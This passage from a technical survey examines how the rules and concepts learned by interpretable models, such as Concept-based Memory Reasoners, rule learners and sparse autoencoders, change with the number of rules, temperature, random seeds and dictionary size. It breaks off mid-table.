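| | no income, no savings, owns home, missed payment |

When allowed a third rule, the model splits the first of its two rules because that rule covers 40 applicants and the second covers only 20. If the groups had been the same size, it could have split either rule. The two-, three- and four-rule models can all give the same predictions, yet the two-rule and four-rule models have no rules in common. Their containment score is therefore 0, even though it ignores rules that the larger model adds. A learner such as SIRUS, which ranks candidate rules and keeps the top ones, would still have its first two rules when allowed four.

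Another setting, β, determines how much correct predictions count relative to resemblance. Debot and colleagues tried six values from 0.1 to 30 and chose 0.1 for digit addition and 30 for photographs of faces. With a higher β, the model is more likely to treat a concept as irrelevant if the encoder often mispredicts it, so β can change the rules even when their number stays fixed.

The researchers chose some settings, including β and the number of rules, partly by looking at the learned rules, so the published rulebooks come from settings at which the rules looked sensible.

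### Flat accuracy on restaurant reviews

Debot and colleagues varied the number of rules using CEBaB, a dataset of restaurant reviews whose 12 concepts record whether food, ambience, service and noise are each good, bad or unknown. They trained the model to answer one of the dataset's two questions, using three seeds, and found similar accuracy for every number of rules they tried. They present this as robustness, which is fair as a claim about accuracy, but they did not compare the rules themselves.

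The two can diverge because, as they proved, the selector can produce any prediction from three suitable rules. Even two rules are enough, such as "owns home" and "does not own a home". Exactly one of these holds for any applicant, so the selector can approve the applicant by picking that rule or refuse by picking the other. The selector reads the whole application, so it can base this choice on anything in it.

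With two or more rules, no level of accuracy depends on any particular rule. One would expect a flat accuracy curve whether the rules stayed the same or every model in the sweep had a different set.

The resemblance term discourages such solutions but doesn't rule them out. On CEBaB, with up to 15 rules allowed for each question, the published rulebook lists seven for negative reviews. One is empty, so it always holds. Three can never hold because they require the food to be both good and bad. The other three describe recognisable kinds of review, such as one with bad food and service that is not good. The rulebook for positive reviews also has an empty rule and an impossible one, and with these two alone the selector could give any answer to any review.

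The impossible rules are harmless, because the model can only make a negative prediction by using a rule that fails. The empty rule is more concerning, because when the selector uses it to classify a review as negative, the explanation contains no concepts. A sweep would be more informative if it also reported how much weight the selector puts on the empty rule at each size.

In one experiment on photographs of faces, nearly all of the model's accuracy came from the selector. Debot and colleagues reduced the number of concepts step by step, and accuracy remained high throughout. When the only concept left was whether the person has a five o'clock shadow, the model learned three rules: an empty one, one that requires the shadow and one that requires its absence. It learned the same three for recognising black hair, wavy hair and men, so someone who read only the rules could not tell what each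 rulebook was meant to recognise. Debot and colleagues say these rules are not meaningful.

Removing concepts from the digit-addition task had a similar effect. Without the concepts for the digits 0 and 1, the accuracy of a decision tree that predicts from concepts alone fell from 96.7% to 77.6%. The Concept-based Memory Reasoner's accuracy fell only from 97.3% to 94.7%, even though it could no longer express many of the correct rules. For 1 + 3 = 4, it learned a rule that requires a 3 and none of the other digits from 2 to 9. That rule also holds for 0 + 3, so the selector has to avoid choosing it in such cases.

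The rules still matter to some extent. In a further test on restaurant reviews, Debot and colleagues gave the model the rules of a trained decision tree and did not let it learn any others. The model was more accurate than the tree, so the selector improved accuracy without any change to the rules. Letting the model learn 15 more rules raised accuracy again. A fixed set of rules may not include one that holds for an example whose right answer is yes, and then no selector can produce that answer.

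### Merged rules in digit addition

Each case in the digit-addition task consists of two images of handwritten digits. There are ten concepts for each image, one per digit, and a separate yes/no question for each sum from 0 to 18. The correct rulebook for a sum of 3 has four rules, for 0 + 3, 1 + 2, 2 + 1 and 3 + 0. With up to 20 rules per sum, Debot and colleagues found exactly the correct rules for all three seeds.

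Another experiment used only nine rules, deliberately too few, and some rules merged. One rule for a sum of 3 requires the first digit to be 1 or 3 and the second to be 2 or 0. The selector can use it for both 1 + 2 and 3 + 0, but the rule also holds for 1 + 0 and 3 + 2, which do not add up to 3. The model gets those right only if the selector sends them to a rule that does not hold for them. Merging has therefore moved part of the arithmetic out of the readable rulebook and into the selector, which people can't read.

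After 300 rounds of training, Debot and colleagues added every missing correct rule except one and trained for another 100 rounds. The selector began to use the added rule for 1 + 2, and the merged rule narrowed to 3 + 0. In all runs, the learned rules converged to the correct ones.

The limit of nine rules can't explain the merging for a sum of 3, which needs only four. Only a sum of 9, with ten pairs of digits, needs more than nine rules.

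The training objective doesn't favour this merger either. The merged rule makes four concepts irrelevant, which multiplies the score of each case by 0.5⁴ = 1/16, whereas separate rules avoid this penalty. The model could have scored better with the places it had for rules, so training probably stopped at a local optimum. The original method already resets the selector's weights at regular intervals during training to guard against local optima.

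Besides the number of rules, the two experiments differed in the selector's input and in how the final model was chosen. With 20 rules, the selector received the predicted digits, while with nine it received the image network's internal representation, from which the digits may be harder to separate. The final model was the version with the lowest validation loss in the 20-rule experiment and the lowest training loss in the nine-rule experiment.

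Two other experiments suggest that neither difference is enough to cause merging. In the version without concepts for 0 and 1, the selector also received the internal representation, and the model was allowed up to 20 rules. It still found every correct rule for the sums from 11 to 18, which don't involve those digits. On a simpler task, deciding whether a single coloured digit is even or odd, the selector again received an internal representation and the choice of version again depended on training loss. The model was allowed six rules and found the five correct ones with every seed. These tasks differ from digit addition in other ways, so they don't prove that the limit of nine caused the merging. Allowing more rules than needed may help because it gives training more chances to find each correct one. Testing this would require training the same model at every limit from, say, 4 to 20,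 changing only the limit.

The attempted repair has a similar weakness because it added correct rules, enlarged the rulebook and lengthened the training all at once. Adding empty rule slots instead of correct rules would have shown whether the model needed the experts' knowledge or only a larger rulebook.

For a sum of 9, a limit of nine rules forces two of the ten pairs to share a rule. Any two can be merged, and each choice makes four concepts irrelevant, so if all pairs are equally common, the objective has 45 equally good rulebooks. If each seed ends at one of these at random, two seeds would share 6.4 of their nine rules on average, a Dice index of 0.71. With a tenth rule the best rulebook is unique, and if every seed finds it, the index is 1. Accuracy can be the same at both sizes, so a sweep that records only accuracy would not show when the explanation becomes repeatable.

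### Rules that predict concepts

In the original model, the rules explain the final answer, but a neural network predicts the concepts directly. *Interpretable Hierarchical Concept Reasoning through Attention-Guided Graph Learning* (Debot, Barbiero and colleagues, 2025) extends the model so that rules also predict concepts from other concepts. For example, a rule might predict savings from a steady income. The neural network predicts only the *source* concepts, whose rules are all empty. For every other concept, a selector picks one of its rules based on the concepts that concept depends on and on further information from the input.

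The rules must not be circular, with income predicting savings and savings predicting income. The model prevents this by learning a priority for each concept and using each concept only in rules that predict lower-priority ones. The rules form a graph with arrows from each concept to those it helps predict.

The number of rules per concept is again a hyperparameter, and Debot and colleagues prove that two are enough for the model to match any neural network classifier. Accuracy is therefore no better a guide to the rules than before, and now the graph can change too. A concept is no longer a source once any of its rules has a condition, so allowing one more rule can add arrows to the graph and turn a source concept into one that rules predict. A comparison between models with different numbers of rules should cover the arrows as well as the rules.

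In the lender's data, income and savings always coincide. The rules "savings if steady income" and "steady income if savings" therefore fit equally well, but the model can use at most one of them because the graph cannot contain cycles. A developer who prefers one direction can impose it, since the model lets people change the graph and the rules during training. Debot and colleagues stress that the graph shows how the model reasons and is not meant to recover cause and effect. If the arrow reversed at another setting, each graph would therefore still be correct about its own model.

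### Other sweeps over rules and concepts

Without a selector, accuracy can depend more on the number of rules. In *A Logical-Rule Autoencoder for Interpretable Recommendations*, Pan, Wei and Zhu (2026) learn rules that recommend films based on what a user has watched. A rule joins films with "and" or "or", and can require that the user has not watched a film. Each rule that holds raises or lowers a film's score. They trained models with 500, 1,000, 2,000, 5,000 and 10,000 rules on ratings from 6,040 users. Ranking quality rose up to 2,000 rules and then levelled off or fell slightly.

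Pan and colleagues attribute the peak to too little capacity in models with fewer rules, and to redundant rules and overfitting in models with more. They did not compare the rules learned at different sizes, so it is unclear whether the model with 5,000 rules keeps the smaller model's 2,000 and adds redundant ones, or learns a different set.

Their example recommendation shows how the explanation could change. A user has watched *The Shawshank Redemption*, *Schindler's List* and *Forrest Gump*. One rule requires all three films and adds 0.87 to the score of *The Green Mile*. Another requires any one of four films, including the first two, and adds 0.72. For this user, any other split of the 1.59 total would give the same score. A model trained with a different number of rules could put most of the weight on the second rule and make the same recommendation for a much vaguer reason. The difference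 would affect the score only for users who satisfy just the second rule, such as someone who has watched only *The Godfather*.

*Learning to Reason* (Srinivas, Niemeijer and Köster, 2026) presents KLUE, a method that reverses the usual order by drawing up rules at random before training, such as "concepts 5 and 12 imply dog". It then learns what the numbered concepts should mean for the rules to help recognise objects in photographs. When the number of concepts was varied from 10 to 160 on the PASCAL VOC dataset, mean average precision, a measure of classification quality with a maximum of 100, stayed between 92.1 and 92.5. It ranged from 91.2 to 92.4 when the number of rules per class and the number of concepts per rule were varied.

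The range is narrow partly because an ordinary classifier makes the initial prediction and the rules only adjust it. The same network without rules scored 89.7, so the rules add about three points in total. Srinivas and colleagues take the flat result as a sign of robustness but also suspect that many of the concepts are redundant.

Counting shared rules would be meaningless for KLUE because a rule fixed in advance can have the same wording in two models but different meanings. For example, "concept 5" can come to mean fur in one model and grass in the other.

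Rules can also vary between runs of a method whose reported results come from the best run. *Visual Perceptual to Conceptual First-Order Rule Learning Networks* (Gao, Soldà and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that learns rules about objects in images without object labels. In one task, a positive image contains two pairs of objects with matching shapes, one pair in a single colour and the other in two colours. One learned rule selects images with a yellow and a red triangle, and 75% of the images it selects are positive. Another matches one particular combination of both pairs, so it selects only positive images but misses others. The paper reports the highest accuracy from ten runs, which shows what the method can achieve, but a user who trains it once may get a different rule.

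Gao and colleagues also report a case where the score clearly shows the effect of a limit on size. Describing the multiples of three by repeatedly adding one takes a rule with four variables, more than their method could handle within its time limit. The rules it learned cover only zero, and there was no selector to supply the missing arithmetic, so the method failed to recognise the other multiples.

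In *What Do Differentiable Rule Learners Need?*, Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez (2026) provide the most direct evidence that accurate predictions don't depend on particular rules. They tested which parts of a rule learner matter for its performance on 42 tabular datasets. Rules drawn at random, with only their weights learned, were more accurate than every published differentiable rule learner they tested (differentiable learners are trained by gradient descent, as neural networks are). Two random draws would usually share few rules, yet both can score well.

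One test separated the effect of the rules from the effect of their weights. A learner called RRL had a macro-F1 score (an average over classes, with a maximum of 100) of 67.0 as published, 71.3 when its rules were kept and the weights relearned, and 66.3 when its rules were replaced with random ones and weights were learned for those. Replacing every rule therefore lowered the published score by less than a point. The search for rules was still worthwhile, because RRL's own rules scored five points higher than random ones when the weights were relearned. For the three other learners in this test, random rules did clearly worse than the published versions.

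Size does affect accuracy in Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez's own model, FLARE. A version with 33 rules on average scored 74.0, while the full version, which averages eight models of 120 rules each, scored 77.7. They average the models to reduce the variance they describe as typical of rule learners. The result keeps every rule from every model, so the rulebook can grow up to eightfold. They list as a limitation that they have not measured how stable the rules are across seeds. Comparing the rules of the small and large versions would therefore not separate the effect of size from the effect of the seed.

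## What happens when the temperature changes

Changing the temperature doesn't change a model's size, so the same seed gives the same starting weights at every temperature. This makes a temperature sweep cleaner than a sweep over the number of rules. But researchers use "temperature" for several different settings. Some affect which concepts enter a rule, while others only affect how firmly the model applies the rules it has.

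### One set of scores at three temperatures

A softmax with temperature T turns the scores s₁, …, sₖ into weights:

wᵢ = exp(sᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ/T)

Suppose a model scores steady income at 2.0, savings at 1.5 and home ownership at 0.2, and its rule includes every concept with a weight of at least 0.2.

| Temperature | Income | Savings | Owns home | Concepts in the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.88 | 0.12 | 0.00 | income |
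| 1 | 0.56 | 0.34 | 0.09 | income, savings |
| 5 | 0.38 | 0.35 | 0.27 | income, savings, owns home |

Savings enter the rule at a temperature of about 0.36 and home ownership at about 2.25, so a sweep from 0.5 to 2 would show no change.

Each rule contains the shorter ones because a softmax never changes the order of the scores, and a cut-off keeps only the highest-scoring concepts. The containment score is therefore 1 for every pair, although the Dice index for the shortest and longest rules is only 0.5. A higher temperature can also make the rule shorter. As the temperature rises, the three weights approach one third each, so with a cut-off of 0.4 the rule at a temperature of 5 would be empty.

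This nesting depends on the scores staying fixed, but they can change if the lender retrains the model at each temperature. Income and savings always coincide in the lender's data, so the model trained at 0.25 might rank savings first and the model trained at 1 might use income and home ownership, in which case the two rules would have nothing in common.

A network can also cancel out the temperature by rescaling its scores. Scores of 0.5, 0.375 and 0.05 at a temperature of 0.25 give the same weights as 2.0, 1.5 and 0.2 at a temperature of 1. If the network can produce scores on any scale, it can express the same rules at any temperature, so the temperature matters only through its effect on training. It changes the weights at the start and how much they respond to each training step. It also changes how large the scores must be to favour one concept, which matters if training penalises large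 values. We can't tell from the formula alone whether retraining would select different concepts or only rescale the scores.

In a model with a selector, such as the Concept-based Memory Reasoner, a softmax can also spread weight over whole rules. Suppose a selector puts 0.4 on a rule that holds for an applicant and 0.3 on each of two rules that don't. The probability of approval is 0.4, so the lender refuses. If the lender lowers the temperature from 1 to 0.25 without retraining, the rules stay the same, but the weight on the first rule rises to 0.61 and the lender approves.

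### The Deep Concept Reasoner

*Interpretable Neural-Symbolic Concept Reasoning* (Barbiero, Ciravegna and colleagues, 2023) presents a model that generates a separate rule for each input. The model represents every concept by a degree of truth between 0 and 1 and by an embedding, which can hold more information. For each class, one network uses a concept's embedding to determine whether the rule should require the concept to be true or false. Another determines whether the concept is relevant. For example, the rule for a banana might be "yellow and not round", with softness irrelevant.

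The model then evaluates the rule using only the degrees of truth, and the prediction is as true as the rule's least true condition. To describe the model as a whole, Barbiero and colleagues collect the rules for all training cases and join them with "or", following earlier work on entropy-based logic explanations of neural networks.

What they call the temperature is not the number that divides the scores. The model computes ordinary softmax weights wᵢ for the k concepts, and the relevance of concept i is

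rᵢ = σ( log wᵢ − (τ/k) Σⱼ log wⱼ )

where σ is the sigmoid function, which exceeds 0.5 when its argument is positive, and τ is the temperature. If we count a concept as relevant when rᵢ is above 0.5, the condition simplifies to

wᵢ > G^τ

where G is the geometric mean of the weights. Raising τ therefore lowers the cut-off and leaves the weights alone. With the loan scores above, G is 0.26. The cut-off is 0.72 at τ = 0.25, 0.26 at τ = 1 and 0.001 at τ = 5, which gives rules with no concepts, two concepts and three concepts. An ordinary softmax with a fixed cut-off kept one concept at 0.25, so the same value can mean different things in two models that both have a "temperature".

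The formula also implies that no concept can be irrelevant once τ reaches k, the number of concepts, because no logarithm of a weight can be more than k times the average. Barbiero and colleagues set τ to 100 for their synthetic tasks, photographs of faces and a dataset of molecules. These tasks had between two and 30 concepts, so according to the formula every concept's relevance would be practically 1, whatever the network had learned.

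At such a setting, a rule that holds is a list of the input's concept values. In the lender's original data, each of the four approved groups would get its own rule containing all four concepts. Any two models that approve the same applicants would produce identical rules for them, even if one model relied on income and the other on savings. Structural stability would be perfect because the rules would no longer show which concepts matter.

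This affects how to read some published results. In the XOR task, the answer depends on whether exactly one of two concepts is true, and the model recovered the correct rules. Those rules use both concepts, so the result tests whether the model assigns the right roles, but not whether it selects the right concepts. In another synthetic task, the label depends only on the quantities behind two of the three concepts, but the published rules and the reference rules they are compared with both contain all three.

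Barbiero and colleagues also report that explanations stay stable under small changes to the input. That experiment keeps the trained model fixed, and with τ at 100 the relevance scores can hardly vary.

One experiment on CUB, a set of bird photographs with well over a hundred concepts, assessed how the temperature controls the number of concepts in a rule. The reasoner was trained on concept embeddings from a pre-trained model at seven temperatures from 0.1 to 10, with five seeds at each. The paper describes no measure of whether the rules kept the same concepts as the temperature changed.

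The design would suit a test of whether the rules stay the same when the temperature changes. The concepts have the same meaning in every model because the embeddings are pre-trained, and one could use the 35 models to compare the effect of the temperature with that of the seed. Since each photograph has its own rule, one would have to compare the models photograph by photograph, using a measure of agreement that corrects for chance.

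### A temperature in the training loss

Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez replaced the rules of the Rule-based Representation Learner (RRL) with random ones. *Learning Interpretable Rules for Scalable Data Representation and Classification* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) describes the RRL, which compares each numerical variable with randomly drawn bounds, combines the results through layers of "and" and "or", and adds up a score for each class from the rules that hold. Each connection, or edge, in these layers marks a condition that belongs to a rule.

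Here the temperature divides the class scores in the training loss. It can change which rules the model learns, but not which class a finished model predicts, because dividing all the scores by the same positive number leaves the highest one highest. Suppose there are two classes and the correct one leads by 2 points. The loss for that case is 0.0003 at a temperature of 0.25, 0.13 at 1 and 0.47 at 4. At a low temperature, widening the lead barely reduces the loss, so a penalty on large weights can remove edges with little increase in the loss. At a high temperature, additional rules that widen the lead still reduce the loss enough to be worthwhile.

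This probably explains a pattern that Wang and colleagues found on magic04, a dataset of 19,020 cases from a gamma-ray telescope. High temperatures gave better F1 scores than low ones among models with many edges, but worse scores among models with few. However, the learning rate, the strength of the penalty and three constants in the logical layers also varied between these models, so the comparison shows which temperatures suit models of a given size, but not the effect of changing only the temperature. It also covers only the number of edges, not whether they connect the same conditions.

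Wang and colleagues recommend letting the model learn the temperature along with its other parameters. On magic04, the learned temperature did as well as or better than the fixed ones at each level of complexity. A learned temperature is no longer a hyperparameter, so the lender would have one fewer choice to defend. The rules could still depend on the learned value, which may differ between seeds or when another setting changes.

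The random bounds complicate comparing the rules. One seed might produce a bound at an income of 30,000 and another at 31,200, so their rules could differ in wording before training starts. A researcher can avoid this problem in a temperature sweep by keeping the bounds the same, but would need to bin the thresholds to compare rules across seeds.

### Annealing towards hard rules

Some learners lower the temperature during training, which researchers call *annealing*. A hard condition is either true or false, so a tiny change to its threshold usually doesn't change the loss or show which way to adjust the threshold. Annealing starts with soft conditions that can be partly true, then gradually hardens them.

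*What Comes Next and Why* (Bauerschmidt, Valera and Vreeken, 2026) uses this approach in RULES, a model that predicts the next event in a sequence. One example rule predicts that a customer will buy a motherboard or a power supply if they bought a computer case 1–43 days ago and a processor 2–21 days ago. A case bought 44 days ago would satisfy the rule's condition on the case to a degree of 0.27 at a temperature of 1, but only 0.00005 at a temperature of 0.1.

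The model has one temperature for the individual conditions and another for combining them into rules. Both start at 1. After a warm-up period, training multiplies the first by 0.9 every 32 steps. It begins to lower the second only when the first has fallen below 0.0001, because lowering both together made training less stable.

Bauerschmidt and colleagues prove that, apart from rare ties, the soft conditions and rules become hard as the temperature approaches zero. Their proof assumes the learned parameters are fixed, but these parameters change during training, so two annealing schedules could lead to different hard rules.

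A soft model can fit the data well with time intervals that are too wide. As the temperature falls, the intervals get a weaker training signal and may stay too wide, so a processing step after training narrows them. On a dataset of Amazon purchases, too many of the units that represent rules switched off during annealing. Bauerschmidt and colleagues added a loss term that encourages these units to be active, and they also lowered the temperature more slowly on this dataset. The cooling schedule may therefore affect how many rules remain as well as their exact conditions.

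On a dataset of public holidays, the soft and hard versions of the model behaved too differently, so the second temperature was lowered further, to 0.000001 instead of 0.00001.

They also have a measure that could compare two schedules. It matches each rule in one set to the most similar rule in the other, based on the predicted events, the events in the condition and the Jaccard index of the time intervals. For instance, the conditions "computer case bought 1–43 days ago" and "computer case bought 3–15 days ago" contain the same event, but their intervals have a Jaccard index of only 12/42 = 0.29.

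Bauerschmidt and colleagues used the measure to compare learned rules with the 20 rules that had generated their synthetic data. The learned rules matched true ones well, but the true rules matched learned ones less well because RULES missed some of them and often replaced long conditions with shorter ones. This comparison tests whether the rules are correct, not whether another schedule would produce the same ones. They acknowledge that the rules can vary between runs. They trained each model with four seeds and selected the best, so the published rulebooks don't show this variation.

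### Rules written by a language model

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It scores the possible next tokens, turns the scores into probabilities using a softmax with a *sampling temperature*, and draws a token at random according to those probabilities. The temperature affects the text without retraining. Suppose the model is about to name the main reason for repayment, and it scores "income" 2.0 and "savings" 1.5.

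| Sampling temperature | Chance of "income" | Chance that two samples differ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 99% | 1% |
| 0.5 | 73% | 39% |
| 0.9 | 64% | 46% |

At a temperature of 0.1, the lender would almost always get the same rule, even though the data would support a rule based on savings just as well. A low temperature makes the model repeat its most probable answer, so the lender would rarely see the alternative.

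In *Policy Learning with a Language Bottleneck*, Srivastava, Colas and colleagues (2024) varied this temperature in a game for two artificial players. A speaker sees which two of five balls are blue and sends numbers to a listener, who has to pick the blue ones. A language model reads examples of successful and unsuccessful play and writes a rule for the listener, such as choosing the same number as the speaker. The rule influences how the listener learns, and the language model writes a new one every 500 rounds.

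The experiment used three temperatures, with five trials at each. In the table, "human-like" measures, from 0 to 1, how similar the listener's behaviour is to the convention people prefer, in which each number stands for the ball with that number.

| Sampling temperature | Reward, 500 rounds | Reward, 6,000 rounds | Human-like, 500 rounds | Human-like, 6,000 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.66 | 0.96 | 0.87 | 0.95 |
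| 0.5 | 0.63 | 0.96 | 0.77 | 0.97 |
| 0.9 | 0.47 | 0.96 | 0.72 | 0.93 |

The sampling temperature made some difference early on, though rewards at 500 rounds also varied by 0.1 to 0.2 between trials. By 6,000 rounds the differences between temperatures had almost disappeared. Srivastava, Colas and colleagues conclude that the method is robust to temperature, which is reasonable for reward and behaviour.

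Neither measure compares the rules directly. Reward is especially uninformative because there are 120 ways to assign five numbers to five balls, and all work equally well if both players use the same one. The human-like score can distinguish these conventions, but it measures what the listener does after learning from both the rules and the game. A listener could reach the preferred convention even if it received quite different rules.

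Comparing only the wording of the rules would not be enough. In these examples, smaller language models wrote a separate instruction for each of the five numbers, while larger ones could write a single sentence telling the listener to copy the speaker. These rules share little text but lead to the same five choices. A fair comparison would check those choices and report the length of the rules separately.

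In another task, one player described an image so that the other could redraw it. Some of the sampled rules specified coordinates in the form "(x, y)" and others "x=0.72, y=0.21", and the players ended up describing images in different styles. So samples can differ in ways that affect behaviour even at the same temperature. To isolate the effect of temperature, a researcher would need to sample many rules from the same prompt at each setting.

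## What happens to concepts discovered without labels when the dictionary changes

When the lender retrains the loan model's concept encoder, anyone with labels for "steady income" can count how often the encoder gets that concept wrong. Retraining a sparse autoencoder can make a concept disappear, split in two or merge with another, but because its concepts were learned without labels, we can't use labels to check which set of concepts is right.

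### How a sparse autoencoder finds its features

A language model represents each token as a vector of activations, with 768 numbers in several of the small models below. Many researchers assume that this vector is roughly a sum of directions, each standing for one property. For the token "Canada", Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Sparse but Wrong*, give "country", "North America" and "starts with C" as possible examples. A sparse autoencoder tries to recover such directions in two steps:

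z = σ(W_enc h + b_enc)

ĥ = W_dec z + b_dec

The encoder turns the activations h into a list z of how strongly each learned feature is active. The function σ sets negative values to zero. The decoder then reconstructs the activations as ĥ by adding up the features' vectors, each weighted by its value in z. These vectors are the columns of W_dec and make up the dictionary, which usually has many more entries than h has numbers.

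With so many entries, countless combinations would rebuild h equally well, so training also has to favour combinations with few active features. The older versions do this with a penalty:

loss = ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σᵢ zᵢ

The first term is the reconstruction loss. A larger λ leaves fewer features active. A *TopK* autoencoder has no penalty and keeps only the k largest entries of z. The average number of active features per token is the *sparsity level*, or L0. Developers have to choose the dictionary size, λ or k, the training length and the type of autoencoder.

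### Same data, different seeds

In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained two TopK autoencoders with 32,768 features each on one layer of Pythia 160M, a small language model. Both were trained on the same eight billion tokens in the same order and differed only in their random starting weights.

Each feature has an encoder vector, which determines when it is active, and a decoder vector, which it adds to the reconstruction. Paulo and Belrose paired the features of the two dictionaries one to one with the Hungarian algorithm, once by encoder and once by decoder. They counted a feature as shared if both pairings gave it the same partner with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. Only 42% of the features were shared. For a dictionary of about 131,000 features on Llama 3 8B, a much larger model, the figure was 30%.

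The share of features found in only one autoencoder fell slowly as more runs were added. With nine autoencoders, about 35% of each one's features appeared in none of the other eight. A curve that levels off above zero fitted this decline better than one that reaches zero, which suggests that new runs will keep adding features that earlier runs missed.

Paulo and Belrose also found that larger dictionaries and higher values of k lowered the overlap between seeds, while longer training raised it. On GPT-2, autoencoders with a sparsity penalty overlapped more across seeds than TopK ones, even at similar sparsity. They attribute the differences between seeds to the many local optima of the loss, though they had expected those optima to share more features.

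All these figures compare seeds at a fixed setting, so they don't show whether the features of a small dictionary also appear in a large one.

Features that only one run finds are often easy to interpret. Paulo and Belrose had a language model explain each feature, then scored the explanation by how well it predicted which texts activate the feature. Features found with more seeds scored higher on average, but many that appeared in only one run also scored well. One of these responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its explanation scored 0.87 out of 1. The feature paired with it in the other dictionary had a similarity of only 0.10 and responded to characters embedded in longer words. Someone with a single dictionary therefore can't tell from the quality of an explanation whether the feature would reappear after retraining.

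Earlier results were more encouraging. Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*, found that penalty-based autoencoders on GPT-2 learned similar features with different seeds. They also trained autoencoders to preserve the language model's output instead of its activations. These disturbed the model's predictions about as little as the standard kind and needed fewer active features per token (27.5 instead of 69.4), but their features differed greatly between seeds. Adding a loss term for the activations in later layers made the features similar again. Many dictionaries can evidently preserve the same output, so the choice of training loss affects how repeatable the explanation is.

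A penalty doesn't guarantee repeatable features either. In *PHYSSAE*, Patil, Eshwar and Honnavar (2026) trained penalty-based autoencoders with 512 features on small networks that solve physics equations. Only 1–2% of the features had a similarity above 0.7 across seeds. The average similarity was between 0.33 and 0.37, not far above the value of about 0.27 expected for a random vector's best match in a dictionary of this size. Between 77 and 141 of the 512 features were active at once, a far larger share than in the language-model dictionaries, which may leave many more ways to rebuild the same activations.

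Patil and colleagues argue that the mismatch is harmless because removing a feature affects a similarly concentrated part of the solution whichever seed is used. But that comparison varies the seeds of the physics networks, not those of the autoencoders. They also cite a spread below 0.05 for four of the six equations, but their results table gives spreads of 0.11 to 0.33.

### Splitting and merging as the dictionary grows

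When a dictionary grows, a general feature may split into specific ones, much as the loan model's rules did when it could learn more of them. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) describes an example from earlier work by Bricken and others. A small dictionary had one feature for base64, a way of writing data as text, and a larger one had separate features for its letters, its digits and encoded ASCII text.

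Leask and colleagues tested whether larger dictionaries only divide up what smaller ones already contain by adding features from a larger dictionary to a smaller one, one at a time. If the reconstruction improved, the feature carried information that the smaller dictionary lacked. If it got worse, the smaller dictionary already represented that information, and adding the feature counted it twice. On GPT-2, features whose closest counterpart in the smaller dictionary had a similarity below 0.7 tended to improve the reconstruction, so they used this cut-off to sort the rest.

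Leask and colleagues compared eight dictionaries on GPT-2, with 768 to 98,304 entries, and two on the language model Gemma 2 2B. The larger dictionaries contained finer versions of features in the smaller ones, as well as new features that the smaller ones had missed. The researchers could turn one dictionary into the next size up by adding the new features and then swapping groups of related ones, and both steps improved the reconstruction on average.

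Enlarging a dictionary can also merge features. Suppose a network represents three colours and three shapes using six directions at right angles to each other. A small dictionary might have six features, one for each colour and shape. A larger one might have nine, one for each combination, such as "blue square". Both can rebuild a blue square perfectly, the small dictionary with two active features and the large one with one. If blue and square each have an activation of 1, their total penalty is 2λ. Training favours the combined feature because it needs an activation of √2, which reduces the penalty to 1.41λ.

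This example also shows a weakness of the 0.7 cut-off. The vector for "blue square" has a cosine similarity of 0.71 with both "blue" and "square". A researcher comparing decoder vectors would conclude that all six original features had survived, even though no feature in the larger dictionary means just "blue".

To look for features in real dictionaries that combine simpler ones, Leask and colleagues trained a second sparse autoencoder on the decoder vectors of the first. It split a feature for "Einstein" into "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person", among others. Many of these parts resembled features in smaller dictionaries. An explanation might therefore list one feature or several for the same activations, depending on the dictionary's size. Leask and colleagues call the choice of size subjective and recommend trying several to see which suits the task.

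### When the sparsity level is wrong

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso argue that there is a correct sparsity level, and that missing it corrupts the learned features. They tested this on artificial activations built from known features. Researchers often treat the level as a free choice between shorter explanations and better reconstruction.

The smallest test used five features, each active in 40% of cases, so that two were active on average. One feature, A, tended to occur with the other four. With an L0 of 2, the autoencoder recovered all five exactly. With an L0 of 1.8, training moved it away from the correct answer even when it started there, and its learned versions of the other four features each included some of A. If A tended to be absent when the others were present, they included a negative amount of it. In a language model, a feature for French poetry might similarly include a negative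 amount of "Harry Potter".

A larger test had 50 features, with 11 active on average. At an L0 of 18, many of the learned features were still correct, but at an L0 of 5, every one was a mixture. The mixtures had a reconstruction error of 2.73, against 4.88 for the correct dictionary at the same L0, so a developer who compared dictionaries by reconstruction error would reject the correct one. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso prove that when L0 is too low, the correct dictionary does not minimise the expected error, so better training would not help.

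The order of settings during training also mattered. The autoencoder learned the correct features when L0 started at 20 and fell to 11, but many features were still wrong at the end when L0 started at 2 and rose to 11. Two developers could therefore end up with different concepts at the same sparsity level.

Nobody knows the true features of a real language model, so Chanin and Garriga-Alonso propose an indirect check, which averages the absolute cosine similarity over all pairs of decoder vectors in a dictionary. Mixed features share components, which raises the average. In the artificial data, the average was lowest at the correct L0. On Gemma 2 2B, the L0 indicated by this check matched the one at which a few features best predicted labelled properties of the text. They conclude that most sparse autoencoders in common use have too few active features.

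Paulo and Belrose found that dictionaries with fewer active features agreed more between seeds. But if the number of active features is set too low, correlations in the data push every run towards mixtures, and the runs could agree on the same wrong features. This argument assumes that the network has one set of true features to recover. The artificial data have such a set by construction, but the work of Leask and colleagues gives reason to doubt that language models do.

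### Unstable features within reproducible regions

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 TopK autoencoders on GPT-2, changing only the seed. Each had 16,384 features, of which 64 were active per token. For every feature in one dictionary, they counted how many of the other 95 dictionaries contained a match, meaning a feature with a decoder similarity of at least 0.7. On average, a feature had a match in about 75% of them. They call a feature stable if it reappears in at least 95% of the other runs, and unstable if it reappears in at most 5%.

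They then compared types of autoencoder with the same dictionary size. In the table, explained variance is the share of variation in the activations that the reconstruction captures. JumpReLU autoencoders learn a threshold for each feature, and HierarchicalTopK trains one dictionary to work at several sparsity levels.

| Type | Active features | Explained variance | Stable | Unstable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
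| Penalty | 62 | 0.833 | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| HierarchicalTopK | 64 | 0.876 | 71.6% | 2.8% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 0.884 | 62.0% | 3.4% |
| JumpReLU | 93 | 0.902 | 60.2% | 3.8% |
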